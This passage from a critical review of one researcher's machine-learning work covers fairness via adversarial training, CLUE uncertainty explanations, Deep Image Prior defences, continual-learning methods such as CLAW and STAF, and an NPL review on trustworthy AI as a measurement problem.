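| COMPAS, Agarwal's method | 71.2% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS, Hardt's method | 64.4% | Not applicable | 0.01 | 0.01 |
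| Adult, no fairness term | 90.1% | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Adult, one-network method | 88.6% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Adult, with diverse batches | 89.0% | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Adult, Agarwal's method | 86.2% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Adult, Hardt's method | 84.6% | Not applicable | 0.04 | 0.03 |

In these results, improving fairness lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. One of the two versions had the smallest gap, or tied for it, on five of the six measures. The exception was the false positive gap on the Adult dataset, where an earlier method reached zero.

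The accuracy comparisons with other methods are doubtful, though. On COMPAS, the network with no fairness term scored 89.3%, but two earlier classifiers that also ignored fairness scored only 66.8% and 69.0%. A network with two small layers is unlikely to beat other methods by 20 points on the same data. The teams may have used different features, or one of the 12 features may have partly revealed the outcome. The paper does not explain the difference.

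The starting gaps also look too large. In the Adult dataset, 24.1% of people have high incomes, so a classifier that is 90.1% accurate can predict a high income for at most 34% of people. About two-thirds of the people are men, so even if all of those predictions were for men, only about 51% of men would receive one. The gap for yes-or-no decisions therefore could not exceed about 0.51, but the reported gap is 0.71. The method probably reduced unfairness, but by how much is uncertain.

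An adversary's failure to predict the sensitive attribute also doesn't prove that the attribute is gone. The adversary appears to be a single layer, which can detect only simple patterns. Suppose an internal value is 0 for every man, and −1 or +1 equally often for women. An adversary that compares the groups' averages will find no difference, but one that ignores the sign can identify everyone's gender. Adel and colleagues also tested statistically whether the two groups' representations follow the same distribution. The test detected a difference less often with diverse batches than without them, but such a test can also miss real differences.

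They also prove an upper bound on the difference between the two groups in the whole population, given the difference in the training data. The bound covers only differences that a chosen family of classifiers can detect, so a stronger adversary could still detect others. They mistakenly argue that training f reduces one of the bound's terms, the Rademacher complexity. This term measures how flexible the whole family of classifiers is, so training one member does not change it.

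### Explaining uncertainty

With Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, Adel worked on explaining why a model is unsure. The method, CLUE, is for models such as Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of plausible parameter values and can therefore estimate their own uncertainty. CLUE looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model confident. It searches the latent space of a VAE for the point z with the lowest value of

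uncertainty about the decoded input + distance from the original input

The VAE keeps the result plausible. Changing the input directly could produce useless advice, such as that a loan applicant would have been approved if they were −10 years old.

In a user study, participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. They were right 82.2% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain case, 62.2% when a person had chosen it, and 61.7% when it was chosen at random. When a simpler method that follows the gradient of the uncertainty generated it, they were right only 52.8% of the time. CLUE's advantage is large, but each figure comes from ten graduate students in machine learning, who may not be typical of the doctors or loan officers who would use such explanations.

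The automated tests were less one-sided. The first set weighed the uncertainty removed against the size of the change to the input, and CLUE won four of ten comparisons outright. The second set measured how realistic the changed inputs were. Antorán and colleagues count eight wins out of ten for CLUE, but by their figures it won six and tied one. A follow-up, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), describes how to generate several explanations for one input and summaries for groups of inputs.

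A version of the CLUE paper that cites work from 2021 lists Adel at both Cambridge and the University of Liverpool. The University of Glasgow submitted *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models* to REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research. Universities could submit work done elsewhere only if its author was on their staff on 31 July 2020. After his fellowship, Adel was therefore probably at Glasgow in mid-2020 and at Liverpool by 2021, so both Cambridge accounts of his next post may be right.

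### Altered images and new tasks

In the 2019 workshop paper *Exploring Properties of the Deep Image Prior*, Kattamis, Adel and Weller studied adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier fail. The Deep Image Prior trains a network from scratch to reproduce a single image. The network reproduces the main features first and the disruptive changes later, so stopping the training early can remove those changes.

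The team tested the Deep Image Prior as a defence on 500 images that a standard classifier had labelled correctly. Five attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 5.8% on average, and 1,000 steps of the Deep Image Prior restored it to 70.6%. An earlier defence averaged 57.3% on three of the attacks, and the Deep Image Prior did better on all three. But it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 100% to 79.6%, and it is slow because every image needs its own training run. The paper includes no test against an attacker who knows about the defence. *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* (2026) applies the technique to CT scans, where it needs only a single noisy measurement.

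Adel and Weller (2019), in *TibGM*, turned to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Such agents often have to start again when the task changes. TibGM divides the latent representation into local variables, one set for each time step, and global variables, z, that should remain useful in other tasks. Its objective is to maximise

I(a, b) − β I(z, b | s)

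where a is the action, s is now the state of the environment, and b records whether the action was the best one. The first term favours actions that earn rewards. The second discourages z from storing information about the current task's rewards, which leaves it free to describe the environment in general. For a reward r of zero or less, the probability that an action counts as best is eʳ, so a reward of 0 gives 100% and a reward of −1 gives 37%.

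On six simulated robot tasks that required adaptation, TibGM clearly beat two specialised methods. A four-legged robot that had to run in varying directions scored 684 points with TibGM and 311 with the better of the other two. Adel and Weller also tested a version that explores before it receives any rewards. In a task where a car must gain momentum to climb a hill, this version reached the top within 5,000 steps in 632 of 1,000 trials, compared with 394 for the best earlier method. Its results on the standard benchmarks are less clear. Adel and Weller write that it was significantly better on all six, but also that the version without exploration did significantly better on one of them, a walking task.

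### The trust and transparency project

The Leverhulme Trust funded Adel through LCFI for four of the five papers, and LCFI lists those four on his profile. The fifth paper, CLUE, credits LCFI funding only to Weller and Umang Bhatt. CLUE fits by subject in the transparency strand of Weller's LCFI project, alongside the work on interpretable representations. The Deep Image Prior and TibGM papers fit the reliability strand best, and none of the five addresses the trustworthiness strand. The University of Cambridge's description of the project does not mention fairness, but fairness is among the aims of the wider programme in LCFI's *AI: Trust and society*.

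The poster for *One-network Adversarial Fairness* lists safety, interpretability and fairness as goals for machine learning besides accuracy. In their 2018 paper, Adel, Ghahramani and Weller argue that people must take part in judging and improving interpretability, since its purpose is to explain things to them. Antorán, Adel and their colleagues hold that a transparent system should also show people when it is uncertain of the answer. They recommend explaining a model's prediction only when the model is confident, and otherwise explaining its uncertainty, because an uncertain prediction may be wrong and may depend on accidents of training, such as the parameters' random starting values.

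## Continual learning and trustworthy AI, from Cambridge to NPL

Adel's work on continual learning used Bayesian neural networks, the kind of model that CLUE explains, to work out how far each parameter can safely change. He started this work at Cambridge and continued it at NPL in the journal papers he wrote alone.

A network that learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and then 2s from 3s, may lose much of its earlier skill. The second round of training changes parameters that the first task relied on, and it doesn't correct the resulting mistakes because the new data contains no 0s or 1s. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on all the data would prevent it, but the old data may be private or too expensive to store. Freezing the network would also prevent it, but would stop the network from learning anything new.

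### The posterior as the next prior

In principle, Bayes' rule solves the problem. If θ stands for the network's parameters and Dₜ for the data of task t, then

P(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ) ∝ P(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁) × P(Dₜ | θ)

The posterior after one task is the prior for the next. It contains everything the old data imply about θ, so an exact calculation would give the same result as training on all the tasks at once.

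Variational continual learning (VCL), which Nguyen, Turner and colleagues published in 2018, uses variational inference to approximate this posterior by a simpler distribution, qₜ. Training on task t maximises

E_q[log P(Dₜ | θ)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

The first term rewards accuracy on the new task, and the second penalises moving away from the previous posterior. Suppose earlier tasks have left two weights with means of 0.5, the first with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second with 1. If the standard deviations stay the same, moving the first mean to 0.7 adds 0.2² / (2 × 0.1²) = 2 to the penalty, while moving the second to 0.7 adds only 0.02. The network therefore learns the new task mainly by changing weights that the old tasks left uncertain.

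Each posterior is an approximation based on an earlier approximation, so errors can build up over many tasks. One version of VCL counters this by storing a coreset, a few examples from every task, and retraining on them.

### CLAW

Many continual learning methods divide a network in advance into shared layers and layers for a single task. If the shared part is too large, training on one task overwrites what the network learned from very different ones, while too small a shared part prevents tasks from helping one another. In *Continual Learning with Adaptive Weights (CLAW)*, Adel, Zhao and Turner (2019) used the data to determine how much each neuron should adapt. CLAW is based on VCL, which Richard Turner, of Cambridge's engineering department, had helped to develop.

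For each task, CLAW multiplies a neuron's shared weights, w, by a factor:

task weights = (1 + bα) × w

The switch α is 1 if the neuron adapts and 0 if it does not. The value of b comes from

1 + b = s / (1 + exp(−a))

where a can be any number and s is the largest factor allowed. If s = 1.6 and a = 0, then 1 + b = 1.6/2 = 0.8. A shared weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 if the neuron adapts and stays at 0.5 if it does not. Whatever the value of a, the adapted weight lies between 0 and 0.8, so CLAW can strengthen or weaken a neuron for a task but cannot reverse its effect.

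An on/off α is hard to train, so in practice Adel and his co-authors draw α from a bell curve with the same mean, p, and the same variance, p(1 − p). With p = 0.5, about a third of the values of α fall below 0 or above 1, and the weight can then go outside the intended range.

CLAW learns the limit s in two steps. It starts from a general value for the neuron and uses half of the new task's data to adjust it for that task. It then uses the other half to update the general value, which is the starting point for the next task. The network keeps the limit it learned for each task, so running it on a test example requires knowing which task the example belongs to. These limits take little storage. The network for one of the digit experiments has about 89,000 weights but only 200 hidden neurons, so storing three numbers per neuron adds 600 numbers per task.

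The published algorithm chooses p by minimising only the KL term, which does not measure how well the network predicts labels. As printed, that term is lowest at p = 0.5 for every neuron, whatever the task. The team's code presumably used the full objective, because otherwise the data could not influence which neurons adapt.

### CLAW's results

The team ran six experiments on five image datasets. Two used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In Permuted MNIST, each task shuffles the pixels in a different fixed way, and in Split MNIST, each task is to tell two digits apart. The others used letters in varied fonts (notMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot) and colour photographs (CIFAR-100).

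The baselines were VCL, with and without a coreset, and five other methods. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Learn-to-grow (LTG) searches for a suitable network structure for each task. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

| Experiment | Tasks | CLAW | Best competitor | VCL, no coreset | EWC |
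|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 | 99.2% | 98.7% (LTG) | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Split MNIST | 5 | 99.1% | 98.4% (VCL with coreset) | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| Split notMNIST | 5 | 98.4% | 97.4% (LTG) | 92.1% | 92.3% |
| Split Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 92.5% | 91.1% (LTG) | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Omniglot | 50 | 84.6% | 83.5% (LTG) | 80.7% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 95.6% | 85.6% (LTG) | 77.2% | 62.4% |

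These were state-of-the-art results in 2019. Adel and colleagues averaged results over ten runs and found every improvement statistically significant. CLAW clearly improved on VCL and took about as long to train. On Permuted MNIST, it needed 667 seconds, compared with 682 for VCL and 32,575 for a method that designs its network by reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell when the team made every neuron adapt or let none adapt.

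The lead over the best competitor was at most 1.4 percentage points in five experiments but 10 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 experiment used a small network with four convolutional blocks and about 360 training images per class. Its result is the most impressive and also most needs independent replication.

The team measured forgetting by tracking accuracy on the first task as the network learned the others. CLAW retained the most accuracy or tied for the most. But this test did not measure forgetting of the second and later tasks. Backward transfer, which Adel describes in his 2025 survey, averages the change in accuracy over every task except the last. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80% on one of two such tasks and stays the same on the other, backward transfer is −7.5 points.

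### Borrowing from the most similar task

CLAW starts each new task from values learned over all the earlier ones. STAF, the method in Adel's 2024 paper, instead looks for the single earlier task that most resembles the new one. Its network has shared layers at the bottom, layers for the current task at the top, and one adaptation layer between them. For a new task, STAF copies the adaptation layer from the most similar earlier task and trains it further.

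STAF finds the most similar earlier task without storing any old data. A second network, called a prototypical network, learns to recognise which task an example comes from. It represents each task by a prototype, the average position of the task's examples in a latent space. When a new task arrives, this network classifies the new examples before it has trained on them. It can assign them only to an earlier task, and STAF treats that task as the most similar one.

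The similarity also sets the learning rate, which controls how far the copied layer can move:

learning rate = 1 − exp(−d) / (sum of exp(−distance) over all earlier tasks)

where d is the distance to the nearest prototype. If the new examples lie at distances 1 and 3 from two prototypes, the rate is about 0.12, so the layer changes slowly. Distances of 10 and 12 give the same rate, although the new task is then far from both. The formula measures only whether one task is nearer than the others. When there is just one earlier task, the rate is zero and the second task cannot change the copied layer at all.

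STAF also has a task-free version for data that arrive in a stream with no marked boundaries between tasks. If the same earlier task is the most similar one to two successive batches, STAF treats them as one task. Otherwise, it starts a new task. This rule could merge two different tasks that resemble the same earlier one.

Adel supports the method with an upper bound on the error for a new task. The bound adds up the differences between every pair of earlier tasks, doubles the total, and adds a term for the best single earlier task. With 20 earlier tasks there are 190 pairs, so if each pair differs by 0.01, the doubled total is 3.8. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is then uninformative. The doubled total is also unnecessary, because the opening step of Adel's proof gives a valid bound from any one earlier task, and the smallest of these bounds is valid on its own. Adel writes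 that he wanted theoretical support for using the most similar task and was not looking for the tightest bound. The smallest single-task bound would support that idea better, though neither bound proves that copying a layer helps.

The results in the table are averages over 15 runs.

| Dataset | STAF | Best of 15 competitors | STAF without adaptation | Task-free STAF | Best of 9 task-free competitors |
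|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.2% | 94.7% | 80.2% | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| Omniglot | 89.5% | 84.7% | 79.5% | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 96.4% | 71.5% | 63.9% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.7% | 90.9% | 35.4% | 56.8% | 35.3% |
| mini-ImageNet | 83.4% | 75.7% | 32.2% | 49.1% | 32.2% |

Copying from a random earlier task was no better overall than having no adaptation layer, which is good evidence that similarity matters. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because STAF without adaptation did worse than all 15 competitors on CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet. Part of the 50 to 60 point gain there may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

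Some of the comparisons also look unequal. On the four datasets that the 2024 paper shares with the CLAW paper, its figures for VCL and another competitor, Progress & Compress, are within 0.1 points of those in the CLAW paper. But the 2024 experiments used different networks and trained them for 100 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 10 or 15. New runs would be unlikely to match all eight figures this closely, so the figures probably come from the older experiments.

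CLAW is not among the 15 competitors. Its 95.6% on CIFAR-100 would have beaten them all and nearly matched STAF, though CLAW used a different network.

In all six experiments the tasks have separate sets of classes. In *Similarity-Aware Mixture-of-Experts for Data-Efficient Continual Learning*, Mclaughlin, Lee and Su (2026) criticise most existing methods for assuming either that tasks do not overlap or that each has plenty of data. Their method uses similarity and allows tasks to overlap in any way and to have few examples.

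### New classes from a few examples

In most of CLAW's experiments, the network is given the task that each test image comes from. Class-incremental learning withholds this information. In an example from Adel's survey, a model learns to tell 1s from 2s and later 7s from 8s. Without the task information, it must also tell 1s from 7s, although it has never trained on both together.

The few-shot version is even harder because the first task has plenty of data, but later classes may have only a handful of examples each. For example, a task with five new classes and five images per class has only 25 images. A network can easily memorise so few images without learning what defines each class, and it tends to favour classes it was trained on with more data.

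*Adaptive Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Latent Variable Models* (Adel, 2025) addresses this with a method called CIAM, which uses a form of variational autoencoder. When a new class arrives, CIAM adapts the representations of that class and of relevant older classes. Adel reports better accuracy and less forgetting on several standard benchmarks and a set of real medical images.

In the July 2025 survey, Adel describes CIAM as the only Bayesian class-incremental algorithm so far. He counts a method as Bayesian only if it uses Bayesian inference to update the model's parameters from task to task, as VCL does. Using a Bayesian classifier within each task is not enough. He therefore excludes a method by van de Ven and colleagues that trains a separate autoencoder for each class and uses Bayes' rule only to choose between classes. *MoTiC*, a few-shot method from later in 2025, would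 probably not qualify either, because it uses Bayesian analysis to improve the average representation of each new class rather than to update a distribution over the network's parameters.

It is less clear that CIAM meets the definition. An autoencoder of this kind normally infers a posterior over the latent variables of each example, not over the network's parameters. The survey sets out the parameter update for VCL in full but does not show how CIAM does the equivalent. The claim that CIAM is the only such method is therefore Adel's own, and it depends heavily on what he counts as meeting the definition.

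CIAM competes with many non-Bayesian methods. *Frugal Incremental Generative Modeling using Variational Autoencoders* (2025) also uses an autoencoder, but protects old knowledge by restricting the directions in which training can change the parameters. *Sculpting Margin Penalty* (2025) merges small add-on modules and recalibrates the classifier on every class seen so far, and reports state-of-the-art few-shot results on three image benchmarks. In *Feature-Space Generative Models for One-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, Foster, Paramonov and colleagues (2026) address the extreme case of one example per new class.

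### What remains difficult

Adel still regards catastrophic forgetting as the central problem of continual learning. The main remedies all have drawbacks. Storing or generating old data takes memory and computing time and may breach privacy, and adding parts to the network for each task makes it grow. Restricting changes to important parameters avoids these problems but relies on repeated approximations.

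He lists four other difficulties. One is interference, in which knowledge from an unrelated task makes a new task harder to learn. Another is scale, since VCL needs both a mean and a variance for every weight, and more accurate approximations of the posterior usually take more computation. There are also very few Bayesian methods for class-incremental learning. Finally, most methods need clear boundaries between tasks, but real data may change gradually.

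Adel's main proposal is to let models learn from the data how much to share between tasks, with CLAW as a starting point. He also suggests developing a Bayesian version of STAF. Drawing on psychology, he speculates that a network may retain information it can no longer use, much as people sometimes fail to recall a word they still know. If so, researchers could look for cues that recover the information, and poor accuracy on an old task would not prove that the network had lost what it learned. The survey includes no experiment to test this idea.

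### Inspecting pipes

NPL's pipework project with Subtera was a more applied use of machine learning. BINDT reported a high probability of correct classification for corrosion and moisture, and a low rate of false alarms. Subtera planned to add a "decision support" function to its products earlier than it could have without the project.

Adel said that, to the team's knowledge, NPL's model was one of the first automated decision-making frameworks to learn from this type of data. He added that NPL's algorithms generated synthetic data and cleaned existing data. The report shows that Subtera found the work useful enough to develop further, but it has no accuracy figures, sample sizes or comparison with human inspectors.

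### Trustworthy AI as a measurement problem

The nearest thing to a public position on trustworthy AI from Adel is the 2024 review that he wrote with Sam Bilson, Mark Levene and Andrew Thompson of NPL. Adel and colleagues divide the subject into three themes:

- Technical: reliability, robustness, security, resilience, and the ability to work on new data.
- Socio-technical: interpretability, explainability, privacy and freedom from bias.
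- Social: transparency, accountability and fairness.

The review was written jointly and much of it summarises earlier NPL reports, so some of its opinions may not be Adel's. The part on explainable AI is closest to his own research. It recommends prediction difference analysis, a method he developed with Zintgraf, Cohen and Max Welling, which highlights the areas of an image that count for or against a network's decision.

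In the same part, the four researchers argue that people would tolerate an unfair model more readily if it could explain its reasoning. They offer no evidence for this, and it is a weak argument for explainability because an explanation that makes people accept an unfair decision does not make the decision fairer. In his 2019 work on fairness, Adel used a better test by measuring the gaps between groups.

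The review's main contribution concerns uncertainty. In metrology, the science of measurement, a result without a stated uncertainty is incomplete. For instance, if a thermometer reads 20°C with a standard uncertainty of 0.5°C and its errors follow a bell curve, the true temperature is about 95% likely to be between 19°C and 21°C. Adel and colleagues want machine learning results to include a stated uncertainty too. They treat a trained model as a measuring instrument whose formula is itself uncertain because it comes from data instead of physics.

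They distinguish random variation in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) from doubt about the model (epistemic uncertainty). More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not usually aleatoric uncertainty. A model whose uncertainty estimates cover only random variation will be overconfident on inputs unlike any in its training data.

The review repeats seven requirements from a 2021 NPL report. A model must be flexible enough to capture the real pattern without fitting accidents of the training data. Its stated uncertainty must cover random effects, gaps in the data, and input errors carried through to the output. The method must also be principled and work on large models. These last two requirements conflict, because full Bayesian inference takes too much computation for deep networks, and methods that need less are usually less rigorous. Adel's survey describes the same trade-off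 in continual learning, and CLAW is an example. The CLAW paper reports tests of accuracy, forgetting and transfer between tasks, but no test of whether the network's uncertainty was reliable, which is needed to meet the review's requirements.

NPL has applied this approach to thermocouples, temperature sensors that drift when they get very hot. NPL's version contains a small piece of metal with a known melting point. While the metal melts, the reading levels off, and the difference between that reading and the true melting point shows the drift. Staff used to find this plateau by eye. NPL's machine learning group built a model that finds it automatically and estimates the uncertainty, using a few parameters that people can interpret.

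The review also covers certification, in which an outside body checks an AI system against agreed criteria. It recommends checking how an organisation manages the system, how trustworthy the system is, and how its AI components perform in tests. On large language models, it draws on an argument by Hacker and colleagues that regulators should concentrate on those who deploy and use the models, because a developer cannot foresee the risks of every use. Existing laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to developers. The argument is weaker for some of the review's own examples. Personal information and bias can enter a model through its training data, before any deployer is involved, and the developer is usually in the best position to remove them.
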